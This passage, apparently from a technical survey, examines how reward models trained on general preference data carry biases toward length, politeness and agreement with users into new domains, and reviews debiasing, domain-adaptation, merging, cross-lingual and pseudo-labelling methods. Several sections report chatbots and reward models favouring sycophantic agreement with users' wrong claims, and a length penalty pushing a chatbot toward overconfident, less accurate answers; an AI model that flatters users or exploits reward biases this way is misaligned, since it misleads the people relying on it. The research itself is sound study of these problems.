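This conflict could come from the people who label general data. When language models wrote the excerpts from instructions and a few examples, trained readers strongly preferred the human versions, while untrained readers chose the AI versions in 50% to 62% of quality comparisons. Crowdworkers supply many general comparisons, and if their taste resembles that of the untrained readers, a reward model that learns their taste accurately will be wrong by a professional writer's standard. But after ChatGPT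 was fine-tuned on an author's complete works, both groups preferred its excerpts to those by trained writers, and agreement among the trained readers rose to 0.67.

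## Verbosity, politeness and other habits learned from preference data

A general reward model can misjudge answers in a new domain, even when it has the relevant subject knowledge, because it has learned to reward a style feature such as length or a friendly tone. If the better answers in its source data tended to be longer, favouring length made it more accurate on that data. In the target domain, length may be irrelevant or even a fault, and training on the source data can then make the model less accurate.

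### How a length preference survives mixing

Suppose a reward model can see only which of two responses is longer, and adds a weight w to the longer one's score. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the longer response a probability σ(w) of winning. Training loss is lowest when that probability equals p, the share of training pairs that the longer response wins, so

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

In the HelpSteer3 pairs, the longer answer wins 56% of the time, which gives length a weight of ln(0.56/0.44) = 0.24. In the RAIL pairs it wins 34% of the time, which gives a weight of −0.66. In a mix of 90% HelpSteer3 and 10% RAIL, the longer answer wins 53.8% of the time, and the weight is 0.15. A length-only model trained on this mix still picks the longer answer every time, so it is right on only 34% of RAIL pairs, the same as a model trained on HelpSteer3 alone. A model trained on RAIL alone would always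 pick the shorter answer and be right on 66%. The weight reaches zero only when RAIL makes up 27% of the mix.

A real reward model also scores content, so reducing the length weight can help even if it stays positive. For example, if the shorter of two answers deserves 0.2 more for its content, the longer one wins when the length weight is 0.24 but loses when it is 0.15.

The model can avoid this compromise if the prompt reveals the domain. If it has a second weight, v, that applies only to RAIL prompts, the best fit is w = 0.24 and v = −0.90, which add up to −0.66 on RAIL whatever the proportions of the mix. In this simplified setting, 100 RAIL pairs would be enough to estimate the RAIL weight with a standard error of about 0.2. A real model probably needs more, because it has to learn which kinds of prompt should reverse which preferences.

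Anthropic's model trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness seems to have done something like this. In zero-shot transfer, though, a reward model has no target-domain pairs from which to learn the second weight.

### Rewritten pairs that isolate one feature

Many longer answers also contain more content, so researchers can isolate the effect of length by changing an answer's style while keeping its content the same.

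In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features of answers: length, list-like structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). GPT-4o answered a question, rewrote its answer to add the feature, then rewrote that version to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any traces of rewriting should appear in both. They used 100 questions per feature, and a majority of three people decided which version was better. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because those questions were about language-processing research. Vagueness is also the least purely stylistic of the five features, since a vague answer tells the reader less.

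They used two measures:

- Skew is the share of pairs in which a model prefers the version with more of the feature.
- Miscalibration is the share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's.

A model can have the same skew as people and still be badly miscalibrated. If people and the model each prefer the flattering version in half of the pairs, but their choices are independent, they disagree on 50% of the pairs.

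Four reward models trained on the Skywork comparisons disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. The models preferred the padded version in 60.1% of length pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Two judges choosing independently at those rates would disagree on about 49% of the jargon pairs, and the actual disagreement was above 50%, so the models' choices on jargon did not predict people's. Disagreement was lowest for structure, where the models chose the list-like version 89.5% of the time and people chose it about as often.

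The human verdicts are noisy for some features. Average agreement, scoring a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as 2/3, was 71.9% for length and 74.1% for sycophancy. Three people voting at random would average about 75%. A majority verdict on any single length or sycophancy pair is therefore weak evidence, though the overall rates are more reliable because they average over many pairs.

### From training data to model preferences

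To find where these preferences came from, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs. When only one response in a pair was structured, it was chosen 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the share was 54.4%. In the simplified model above, these shares would give weights of 0.64 and 0.18.

On the rewritten pairs, the features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Bharadwaj and colleagues infer that the models amplify small imbalances in the data. They may be right, but a model could show this pattern without amplifying anything. The two rewrites differ in little except the feature, so even a small positive weight on it can decide nearly every pair. The difference in sign is more informative, because it means the models on average rewarded features that people slightly disliked.

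To reduce the miscalibration, they trained on counterfactual pairs. They took training pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the edited response as the rejected one. With 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed.

Miscalibration fell most for vagueness (about 23 points) and jargon (17 points). It fell by 3.4 points for length and rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, but these three changes could be chance. The likely reason for the difference is that the added feature always appears in the losing response, so the model learns to penalize it everywhere. That helps with jargon, which the models favored too much, but not with structure, which they already favored about as much as people did.

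### Politeness and warmth

Politeness is harder to study than length because it can't be counted. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann et al., 2025) used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to mark which of two responses showed more of each of 40 traits, then compared the marks with people's choices. The choices came from MultiPref, which has labels from experts and non-experts; PRISM, which covers value-laden conversations with a demographically varied group; and a sample of Chatbot Arena votes from 2024.

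The table converts their agreement statistics into the share of pairs in which people chose the response with more of the trait. It leaves out pairs in which the responses did not differ on the trait. A share of 50% means no preference.

| Trait | MultiPref | PRISM | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| More polite | 70.5 | 63.0 | 50.5 |
| More empathetic | 72.5 | 63.5 | 53.5 |
| Longer | 67.5 | 63.5 | 58.0 |
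| Refuses to answer | 59.0 | 33.5 | 12.5 |
| Agrees more with the user | 52.0 | 56.0 | 65.5 |
| Agrees even when the user is wrong | 32.0 | 46.0 | 64.5 |

A reward model trained on MultiPref could learn a strong preference for politeness that Arena voters don't share. In the simplified model, the weight on politeness would be 0.87 for MultiPref and about 0.02 for the Arena.

These shares don't isolate politeness, since a polite answer may also be longer or more complete. The marks are also uncertain, because in a separate comparison of chatbots, the Gemini annotator rated Gemini 2.5 Pro as more polite than GPT-4o, while a Claude annotator rated it as less polite. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) used a simpler measure, politeness markers, on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and found almost no correlation with being chosen. But markers can miss tone,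 and an overall correlation could hide a preference for courtesy in some conversations and against it in others.

Neither study measures apologies separately. The closest trait they measure is refusal, which often begins with an apology. Arena voters chose the refusing response only 12.5% of the time, while MultiPref annotators chose it 59% of the time, perhaps because more of MultiPref's refusals were justified. A reward model trained on one of these datasets would therefore poorly predict preferences about apologetic answers in the other.

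On the same pairs of answers in MultiPref, non-experts favoured longer answers more than experts did, and GPT-4 Turbo favoured them slightly more than non-experts did. When applied to a specialist field, a reward model trained on general comparisons labelled by crowdworkers or language models may therefore favour longer answers more than that field's experts do.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is separate from politeness, because a response can correct the user politely or agree with them curtly. In the table, the datasets rank in opposite orders on the two traits. MultiPref annotators liked courtesy and usually rejected responses that agreed with a user's error. Arena voters were indifferent to courtesy but chose the response that agreed with the error 64.5% of the time. Only 2% to 5% of pairs differed in sycophancy, so it would hardly affect a reward model's average accuracy.

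Agreeing with the user is often correct, so it is hard to tell whether a dataset encourages sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (*From Preference Data to Personalization*, 2026) therefore graded both how far each response agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less. This gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries.

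These gaps are small, and in all three datasets the two responses most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference was also for agreeing with true claims. For valid factual claims, the gap was over 14 points in both Anthropic's data and the Arena. For invalid claims about morality or relationships, it was 23.4 points in the Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in Community Alignment.

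Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data doesn't support the simple claim that people generally reward flattery. They also point out that a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model to associate agreement with reward in general. This is a problem for transfer because a reward model may do well on a source where users are mostly right, then fail in a domain such as medicine or law, where people often hold mistaken beliefs.

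*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formally analyses prompts in which the user takes a false position, comparing responses that agree with responses that correct the user. If raters favour agreement on those pairs, the reward model that best fits their preferences will too. The overall preference for agreement in a dataset can therefore be a misleading guide to the risk of sycophancy, which depends on the pairs in which the user is wrong.

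Written principles do not always prevent the problem. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a language model labelled preferences using Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, which discourages sycophancy. The researchers then fitted a reward model to those labels. It scored responses on a written list of behaviours, and it still gave sycophancy a positive weight. Unlike an ordinary reward model, this one had a list of weights the researchers could inspect, so they could forbid positive weights on undesirable behaviours.

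### Corrections that overshoot

Developers have known for years that reward models tend to favour longer answers, but some newer models have the opposite bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school maths. For each problem, they compared a wrong answer with a correct answer of about the same length, and with a padded version of the correct answer nearly three times as long. A model that judged only correctness would prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons. An older model built on DeBERTa preferred the correct answer more often when it was padded, while several newer models preferred it less often. Fein and colleagues attribute the newer models' results to training data curated to remove the preference for length.

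A developer who borrows one of these models can't assume that it is biased towards long answers. The direction of the bias can also depend on the test. The Llama-based Skywork V2 model penalised padding in maths, but the scores it gave on RewardBench 2, a set of varied prompts, still rose somewhat with length.

Their remedy works on the model's internal state just before it computes the score. They average the states for padded answers and for concise ones, and take the difference between the two averages as the direction p that represents length, scaled to length 1. They then replace each state h with

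h − (p · h) p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers in both kinds of model and cost less than a point on RewardBench 2. The same technique reduced a bias against expressions of doubt. Before the correction, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to a correct answer had lowered the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%.

On questions they could otherwise answer, the models sided with a user's wrong suggestion 24% to 63% of the time. Removing one direction couldn't reduce this sycophancy without also reducing agreement with users who were right, or causing other losses. The models seem to represent warranted and unwarranted agreement in much the same way, which would happen if their training data rarely separated the two.

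*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) shows how a correction can overshoot without changing average accuracy. The table gives RM-Bench results for FsfairX, an 8-billion-parameter reward model.

| Correction | Correct answer has the richer style | Equal style | Wrong answer has the richer style | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
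| None | 88.4 | 75.7 | 49.8 | 71.3 |
| Fixed penalty per character | 82.4 | 77.1 | 59.6 | 73.0 |
| Length effect fitted locally and subtracted | 59.6 | 74.1 | 80.1 | 71.3 |
| CIRM | 89.0 | 75.7 | 49.0 | 71.2 |

The locally fitted correction switched the model's preference from elaborate answers to plain ones. The corrected model has the same average as the uncorrected one, so a developer who looked only at the average would conclude that the correction had no effect.

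CIRM, the paper's own method, finds neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, words repeated from the question, exclamation marks or bold text, and fixes them at their median values while the model scores a response. It changes fewer than 2% of neurons and avoids the trade-off in the table, but largely because it barely changes the results.

CIRM had a larger effect when reward models labelled data for training chatbots. With a 2-billion-parameter reward model, CIRM raised a Llama chatbot's win rate on AlpacaEval from 47.5% to 50.1%, while the fixed length penalty lowered the win rate to 40.2%. But when win rates were adjusted for length, the penalty did better, scoring 44.5% to CIRM's 41.9%.

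Some length corrections may overshoot because reward scores don't rise evenly with length. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from length alone. Scores rose steeply among short responses, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly among the longest. A fixed penalty per word is therefore too small for short responses and too large for long ones, so a penalty tuned on short chat replies could overcorrect in a field with long documents.

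### When a correction shifts the problem

A correction can also work as intended but make something else worse. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama chatbot against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token. The highest penalty was 8 reward points per 100 tokens, so deleting a ten-token expression of doubt would reduce the penalty by 0.8 points.

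With the length penalty, average response length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, as intended. But the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Both had stayed at their original levels in training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Hedging adds words, and reward models already tend to score it lower, so a length penalty further favors confident-sounding answers.

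Length may also be linked to sycophancy. The study examined 14,375 chatbot responses to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly and other users had said yes. Responses that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore favour siding with the poster, though sycophancy did not change significantly in the study's training experiment.

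Tests on fixed response pairs can miss such effects. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed test distribution can always distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem or overshoots, even if the true quality of every response is known. The same correction to the same reward model can succeed with one chatbot and fail with another because the two chatbots produce different responses. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to rule out that the problem had shifted. The missing evidence was usually a measurement of other features, such as confidence, after training or best-of-N selection.

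### Choosing corrections for a new dataset

In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) choose corrections separately for each new dataset because biases differ between domains. They first learn how a reward model represents features such as length, confidence and sycophancy, and prepare an adjustment to its final scoring layer for each feature. Given responses from a new domain, they rank the features by how strongly the scores vary with them and by how much each adjustment would change the scores, then apply the adjustments for the highest-ranked features. The method requires no preference labels from the new domain, which makes it attractive where comparisons are scarce.

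Combining several adjustments raised the accuracy of five reward models by an average of 8.3 points on the hard part of RM-Bench, 18.0 on Arena votes in which style conflicts with the preferred answer, and 6.9 on a benchmark of judging biases. When the researchers used one of the adjusted models to select responses and train chatbots, the output was less wordy and less sycophantic, with about the same judged quality.

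But all three benchmarks focus on cases where following style leads to the wrong answer, so reducing the influence of style should nearly always help. The method can detect that scores depend on length in a new domain, but without labels it can't detect whether people there want longer answers. If they do, the same adjustment could lower accuracy.

### When people want length and courtesy

Some of these preferences are correct. People in the rewriting experiment liked structured answers about as much as the models did, and experts in MultiPref also chose longer answers more often than not. The written criterion for counselling included empathy. A reward model that gave such features no weight would ignore something its users value.

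GPT-4o was instructed to lengthen each answer in the rewritten pairs and change nothing else, so people were mostly rejecting padding. The pairs don't show that people dislike long answers in general, because an answer can also be longer because it includes a missing step.

When the content is equal, a reward model should therefore match the preferences of people in the target domain, who are seldom completely indifferent to style. In the rewriting experiment, a well-matched model would have preferred the padded answer about a third of the time and the structured one nearly always. A lawyer reviewing a contract summary might have quite different preferences, which general data can't reveal.

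### When source data dilutes a habit and when it adds one

Small target datasets can contain misleading patterns by chance. Suppose a field has 200 comparisons and its experts don't care about length. The longer answer could still win 43% to 57% of the pairs by chance, and at 57% the fitted weight on length is 0.28, more than HelpSteer3's 0.24. Adding 20,000 general comparisons in which length makes no difference would reduce that weight to almost zero. General data could similarly dilute a flaw in how the target set was built, such as the very short refusals in the original legal pairs.

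This benefit depends on the reward model treating the two domains alike. If the model can distinguish them by their prompts, it can keep the misleading pattern for target prompts only, just as it could keep a correct one. Clearly distinct prompts therefore protect the target domain's own standard, but they also make the other domain's data less effective at diluting accidental patterns in the target data.

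A reward model picks up a habit from source data when the source's judges reward a feature that the target's judges don't, and the target pairs are too few or their prompts too similar to override it. Neutral data corrects the habit slowly because it only shrinks the unwanted weight. On invalid moral claims, for example, it would take about ten Community Alignment pairs to cancel the preference for agreement in one Arena pair. Pairs built to oppose the habit work faster. In the rewriting experiment, 1,000 or fewer of them cut the preference for jargon by 26 points and for vagueness by 30.

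More data from the same source can remove an exaggerated habit, as it did with *WorldPM*'s reliance on length, but it doesn't train the model to drop a preference that the source's judges really have.

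## Training methods for domains without comparisons of their own

A developer with no comparisons from a domain often has other material from it, such as users' questions, unrated answers, or a language model tuned on the domain's text. Some training methods use this material in place of the missing labels. Others change how the reward model learns from comparisons in the source domain. None of these methods adds data on what people in the new domain prefer, so each relies on an assumption about what carries over from the source domain.

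### Making two domains look alike

Wu and Choudhury proposed DIAL, which uses labelled pairs from the source domain and unlabelled prompts and responses from the target. It is meant to stop a reward model from relying on features that distinguish good from bad answers only in the source.

The language model turns each prompt and response into a representation, a long list of numbers. Two small networks read it. The reward head outputs the score. The critic tries to output high numbers for source texts and low numbers for target texts, and the difference between its two averages estimates the distance W between the domains. A penalty keeps the critic's output from changing too steeply, since otherwise it could make the difference as large as it liked. Training alternates between two steps. The critic first learns to widen the difference, and the language model then changes its representations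 to reduce

preference loss on source pairs + λW,

where λ sets the weight of the matching. If the matching succeeds, the critic can't tell the domains apart, and the reward head can apply what it learned from the source pairs to target texts.

Wu and Choudhury tested DIAL with Gemma-2B in four settings. The table's first three rows give pairwise accuracy in per cent, and the last gives rank correlation with human grades.

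| Source | Target | Source labels only | DIAL | Target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English forum answers | Korean, Thai and Chinese translations | 62.1 | 66.1 | 65.9 |
| Forum answers rewritten formally | The informal originals | 67.1 | 70.3 | 72.7 |
| Ten safety comparisons | The rest of the same dataset | 84.5 | 92.0 | 99.9 |
| Fragments of student arguments | Whole student essays | 0.508 | 0.556 | 0.855 |

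Across languages, DIAL did as well without target labels as ordinary training did with them. The matching seems to matter, because a model that learned to predict the target texts alongside the source preferences averaged only 61.7%. But the target texts were machine translations of the same forum data, so the two domains covered the same topics in the same proportions. A developer with such translations could train on them with the English labels, as in the last column. DIAL would be more useful where the unlabelled texts are not copies of the source. Among the tests of that kind, only the one on essays involves domains that differ much. The gain on essays was small, and a model that learned to predict the preferred source texts, without seeing any essays, reached 0.562.

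DIAL should fail under a criterion shift, because it compares texts and has no information about which ones people in the target domain prefer. If tenants and a law firm judge identical pairs by different standards, the texts already match, so DIAL changes nothing and the reward model keeps the tenants' standard. Matching could even do harm, because it trains the model not to distinguish between kinds of prompt. Anthropic's model presumably relied on that distinction to learn separate standards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

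Wu and Choudhury describe a similar failure in a toy task, picking the odd item out of a list. Suppose each source list contains fruits and one vegetable, and each target list contains vegetables and one fruit. A model can match the two sets of representations and still learn to pick whatever isn't a fruit, which is right on every source list and wrong on every target list. In their experiments with five kinds of food, DIAL raised average target accuracy from 32% to 56% (guessing gives 20%), so it often avoided such shortcuts, but not reliably.

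A more promising use is within reinforcement learning, where a chatbot's answers drift away from the ones the reward model trained on, while the criterion for judging them stays the same. Wu and Choudhury matched the reward model to the chatbot's latest answers after every round, on 227 prompts that were harmful or only sounded harmful. The chatbot learned more quickly which prompts to refuse than it did with an unchanged reward model.

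### Staying close to the pretrained model

Representation anchoring needs no data from the target domain. Le and colleagues assume that a pretrained language model already represents much of what matters for judging answers, and that training on one preference dataset distorts those representations. They therefore keep a frozen copy of the pretrained model and penalise the reward model for moving away from it.

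For a response of T tokens, let h_t be the reward model's final-layer state at token t, a list of d numbers, and let k_t be the frozen copy's state at the same token. The distance for that response is

D = (1 / (T·d)) Σ ‖h_t − k_t‖²,

and the loss for a pair is

preference loss + λ (D for the first response + D for the second).

Le and colleagues set λ to 0.0001. Training takes about 14% longer, but scoring requires no extra computation because they discard the frozen copy after training.

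For students that learned from a smaller model's labels, anchoring raised accuracy on the target datasets by an average of 0.9 points compared with plain training on the same labels. It helped in 17 of 24 combinations. The average gain was 1.6 points for helpfulness and 0.3 for harmlessness. Accuracy on the source datasets also rose, by an average of 1.1 points.

The largest gain came when Llama was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful, where the small model's labels had done the most damage. Accuracy rose from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as with HelpSteer3's original labels. Anchoring seems mainly to have stopped the student from learning the small model's mistakes. Le and colleagues did not anchor a model trained on the original labels, so their results don't show whether anchoring would help when the source labels are already good.

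Simpler restraints also worked, but less well overall than anchoring. In the same Llama experiment, stopping training early, limiting the size of the update, and pulling the weights back towards their pretrained values each gave between 56% and 57% on Anthropic Helpful. On UltraFeedback, pulling back the weights did slightly better than anchoring (72.9% against 71.8%). Le and colleagues tried three values of λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. The smallest was best or tied for best in all nine tests, so an even weaker penalty might work better.

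Anchoring failed when Qwen3-8B was trained on HelpSteer3 and tested on Anthropic Helpful. The anchored model scored 56.8%, compared with 59.4% after plain training and 58.4% after training on HelpSteer3's original labels. It also did worse than the 1.7-billion-parameter model that had supplied its labels, which scored 59.4%. Making the penalty a hundred times stronger lowered the score to 54.3%, and anchoring the middle layers instead gave 55.4%.

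When trained on labels based on stated principles, the Qwen student scored 67.6% on Anthropic Helpful, the highest of the students. But it scored only 64.2% on HelpSteer3, where the others scored 73% to 79%. This may be because the two datasets reward partly conflicting things, though their prompts and answers also differ. Preserving the pretrained model's knowledge can't resolve such a conflict, because the source labels still determine how the reward model uses that knowledge.

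### Merging in knowledge of the field

Specialist text is much easier to find than specialist comparisons, and developers have already tuned many language models on it. Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *DogeRM*, combined such a model with a general reward model by averaging their weights:

merged weight = λ · (weight in the specialist model) + (1 − λ) · (weight in the reward model).

If a weight is 0.20 in the specialist model and 0.10 in the reward model, the merged weight at λ = 0.35 is 0.35 × 0.20 + 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.135. The merged model keeps the reward model's scoring layer because the specialist has none. Both models must come from the same pretrained model, or weights in the same position would have unrelated functions. Merging requires no further training, whereas distilling several specialist reward models into one requires preference pairs from every field.

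Lin and colleagues trained a general reward model on UltraFeedback and merged it with models tuned on maths solutions and on code. They also merged an existing reward model built on Mistral with a maths model. The table gives results at λ = 0.35, except for the model merged with both specialists, which gives each a weight of 0.2. The last column shows how often the reward model picked a correct answer from a chatbot's 16 attempts at a grade-school maths problem.

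| Reward model | RewardBench maths | RewardBench code | Best of 16, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, general | 68.2 | 78.9 | 35.3 |
| Merged with a maths model | 85.2 | 84.1 | 40.5 |
| Merged with a code model | 71.8 | 84.3 | – |
| Merged with both | 85.2 | 83.0 | 39.5 |
| Mistral, general | 55.0 | 93.5 | 44.2 |
| Merged with a maths model | 85.0 | 92.6 | 46.6 |

The gains of 17 and 30 points on RewardBench maths probably overstate the benefit, because a model tuned on maths solutions may simply favour the format of the right answers. The gains were 5.2 and 2.4 points when the model picked from a chatbot's own attempts, which avoids this problem.

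The code results are less convincing. The code model raised accuracy on RewardBench, but the maths model raised it by almost as much, so the improvement may have little to do with knowledge of programming. When the merged model picked from 16 attempts at short programming tasks, the share of correct programs stayed at 17.2%. Lin and colleagues point out that this left little room for improvement, because the chatbot rarely wrote a correct program.

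A developer who merges models still needs a few comparisons from the target domain to choose λ. Accuracy fell when the specialist's share was large, and Lin and colleagues recommend λ values between 0.2 and 0.5. They also trained the reward model directly on a small set of maths comparisons, but this raised its RewardBench maths score by only half a point. A small set of comparisons therefore seems more useful for choosing λ than for training.

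The specialist model adds knowledge of what a good solution looks like, while the scoring layer still comes from general preferences. Merging should therefore work in fields where the general model already applies the right criterion, such as correctness, but lacks the knowledge to apply it well. It should do little for a field whose experts want something that general raters don't. Lin and colleagues tested merging only on maths and code, with 7-billion-parameter models, and left law, medicine and finance for later work.

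*Transferring Textual Preferences to Vision-Language Understanding through Model Merging* (2025) merges a reward model trained on text comparisons into the language part of a model that also reads images, without further training. The merged model's preferences come from the text reward model, so the approach assumes that people judge answers about pictures much as they judge answers about text.

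### Reusing a reward model in another language

If the base model is multilingual, a developer can train a reward model on comparisons in one language and use it to score answers in another. In *Reuse Your Rewards*, Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) did this for summaries in six languages, including Turkish and Vietnamese, and for chatbot answers in English, Spanish and Russian. They used each reward model to improve a language model in every other language, through best-of-N selection or, for summaries, reinforcement learning.

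For some language pairs, native or advanced speakers compared the new output with the same language model's output before this step, and in the best cases they preferred the new output more than 70% of the time. PaLM-2-L, a language model, judged summaries for all 30 pairs and rated the selected ones better 58.8% of the time on average. Training a native reward model on machine-translated source data instead gave 57.5%. Reusing the original reward model was therefore at least as good, and one reward model can serve many languages.

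Sometimes a reward model trained on human ratings in another language produced better output than one trained on ratings in the target language. Wu and colleagues suspect that a reward model learns to favour particular words in its own language, and that a language model writing in that language learns to use them. A model writing in Spanish rarely produces the words that an English reward model overvalues, so it has less to exploit. To check this, they predicted the reward models' scores from word counts alone, which explained 65% of the variation when a reward model scored its own language and 63% when it scored another. The difference is in the expected direction but too small to confirm the explanation.

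English was most often the best source, perhaps because its ratings were better or more plentiful. *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment* (2024) likewise found that English-trained reward models scored higher on average than those trained in the target language on a multilingual version of RewardBench. Wu and Choudhury's forum experiments had the opposite result, possibly because their 2-billion-parameter base model was too weak in Korean and Thai for its English training to transfer.

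Newer reward models handle translated text better. *CroCo* (2026) tested the Qwen3-8B version of Skywork V2 on pairs translated into 23 languages, and the model outscored those that the benchmark's creators had originally tested. Because translated pairs keep their original labels, such a benchmark measures how well a reward model applies the original judges' preferences to Turkish text, for example, but not whether Turkish readers share those preferences. Wu and colleagues consider it safe to assume that a good English summary is still good in Spanish, but they accept that judgements may differ more on tasks that depend on culture.

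English is not always the best source either. *GRPO Beyond English* (2026) trained language models on reasoning problems with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. For two Qwen3 models, training in Bengali transferred best to Chinese. Languages with little available text, such as Swahili and Telugu, benefited more from training data in those languages. These experiments tested the final model's reasoning, but a reward model trained on little text in a language would probably also benefit less from data in other languages.

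Programming languages show a similar pattern. Paul and colleagues trained code reward models on equal amounts of data and found that Python comparisons transferred better to other languages that check data types while a program runs, and Java comparisons to languages that check them beforehand. Training on all the languages worked best, although the differences were small.

### Having a stronger model label the target domain

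A developer with prompts from the target domain can also have a stronger language model supply the missing preferences, known as pseudo-labels. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested this on three domain shifts: from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news, from engineering questions to cooking questions, and from cybercrime to violence in PKU-SafeRLHF. They trained and evaluated the final language model. Some of their methods, such as GRPO, use a separate reward model, but others, such as DPO, do not.

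Karouzos and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B write three answers to each target prompt. They marked each one as preferred to the answer already in the dataset, without comparing the two. For news and cooking, they measured how often GPT-5-nano preferred the trained model's output to a human-written reference.

A reward model trained only on the source preferences, which compared Reddit summaries, learned something that applies to news. A Llama-3.1-8B model trained to imitate Reddit summaries won 36.1% of comparisons on news, and reinforcement learning with that reward model raised this to 58.8%. Training on pseudo-labelled news throughout gave a win rate of 80.2%. With DPO, the win rate was 58.1% for source preferences and 78.5% for pseudo-labels.

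The gain could have come from the stronger model's better writing rather than from the target prompts. To separate the two effects, Karouzos and colleagues also had the stronger model write answers to the Reddit prompts. A model trained with DPO on those pairs scored 62.9% on news, so better writing accounts for about 5 of the 20 points and the switch to news prompts for about 16. Training on a tenth of the pseudo-labelled data gave 77.1%, nearly as good as training on all of it.

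In cooking, DPO with pseudo-labels raised the win rate to 75.5%, from 61.5% for the source-trained model. The source-trained model answered cooking questions as an engineer might. Asked why people roast a turkey over chopped vegetables, it wrote mostly about dripping fat, smoke and fire. The standard judge's scores only partly reflected this problem. When Karouzos and colleagues asked the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the source-trained model's win rate fell to 57.6% and the pseudo-labelled model's rose to 79.0%.

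The apparent gain was largest for safety. With a reward model trained on cybercrime comparisons, 39.5% of the Llama model's answers about violence passed a safety filter, compared with 95.6% with pseudo-labels. But the first model scored only 43.9% on cybercrime itself, so transfer was not the main problem. Even the preferred answers in PKU's pairs may be harmful, whereas the stronger model was instructed to decline harmful requests. The filter also doesn't penalise needless refusals, so the score may overstate how well the new model behaves.

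The win rates need similar caution. In a check of 200 pairs, the judge, GPT-5-nano, preferred the stronger model's answers to the human references more than 96% of the time, so a student that imitates those answers will do well with this judge. On the forum questions, people agreed with the judge about as often as they agreed with each other, but Karouzos and colleagues did not measure this agreement for news summaries, where the gains were larger.

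Pseudo-labels also made the summaries more alike. Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 articles and measured how much they differed in meaning, on a scale where 0 means they all mean the same thing. DPO scored 0.24 when trained only on source-domain data and 0.07 when trained with pseudo-labels. For models that imitated the preferred answers without comparisons, the score fell from 0.46 to 0.07. Reinforcement learning preserved more variety, with GRPO's score falling from 0.35 to 0.25.

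The pseudo-labelled model's summaries of articles on food fads, a Greek island and football all opened with "The article discusses" and then described what the author argues or recommends. About 10% of its summaries followed this template, which is close to the stronger model's rate, but only 0.2% of human summaries did. The judge saw one summary at a time, so the repetition did not lower the win rate.

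A reward model trained on these pairs could learn the same habit. The stronger model's answer always beats the dataset's, so the reward model could fit every label just by recognising the stronger model's prose. Even if it learned more than that, it would learn the stronger model's standard. In a field where specialists want something else, the pseudo-labels would train it on the wrong criterion for exactly the prompts it will have to judge.

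## How to measure transfer

The same score can suggest partial transfer or almost none, depending on the baseline. A Llama reward model trained on HelpSteer3 scored 61.0% on Anthropic Helpful, and its advantage over guessing was about half that of a model trained on Anthropic Helpful. But always picking the longer answer would score 59% on that dataset, only about two points lower.

### Four baselines

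Without a model trained on target comparisons, a developer can't tell whether a low score reflects poor transfer or a hard test. The source-trained and target-trained models should start from the same base model and be trained on equal numbers of comparisons, because otherwise a difference in model size, prior knowledge or amount of data can look like a failure of transfer. Even then, a small gap between the two models is encouraging only if the target-trained model performs well, as the PKU result showed.

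The prompted base model shows what the model could do before any preference training. In counselling, it far outscored a Skywork reward model of the same family and size. But a badly worded prompt makes this baseline too easy to beat. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li et al., 2024), which introduced the PPE benchmark, tested how often Claude 3.5 picked correct answers over incorrect ones. It was right 68% of the time with the judging instructions from Arena Hard and 59% with those from AlpacaEval. A developer should try several prompts, including one that describes the field's standard, and choose among them using pairs outside the test set.

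A reward model can score well in a new field just by preferring longer answers. Comparing it with a rule that always picks the longer answer guards against mistaking that preference for an understanding of the field. Frick and colleagues included a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which evidently uses this rule. It matched 59.8% of Chatbot Arena votes, beating five trained reward models, including one with 340 billion parameters. On problems with known solutions, it scored 46%. Where shorter answers usually win, as in RAIL, the comparison should be with a rule that always picks the shorter answer.

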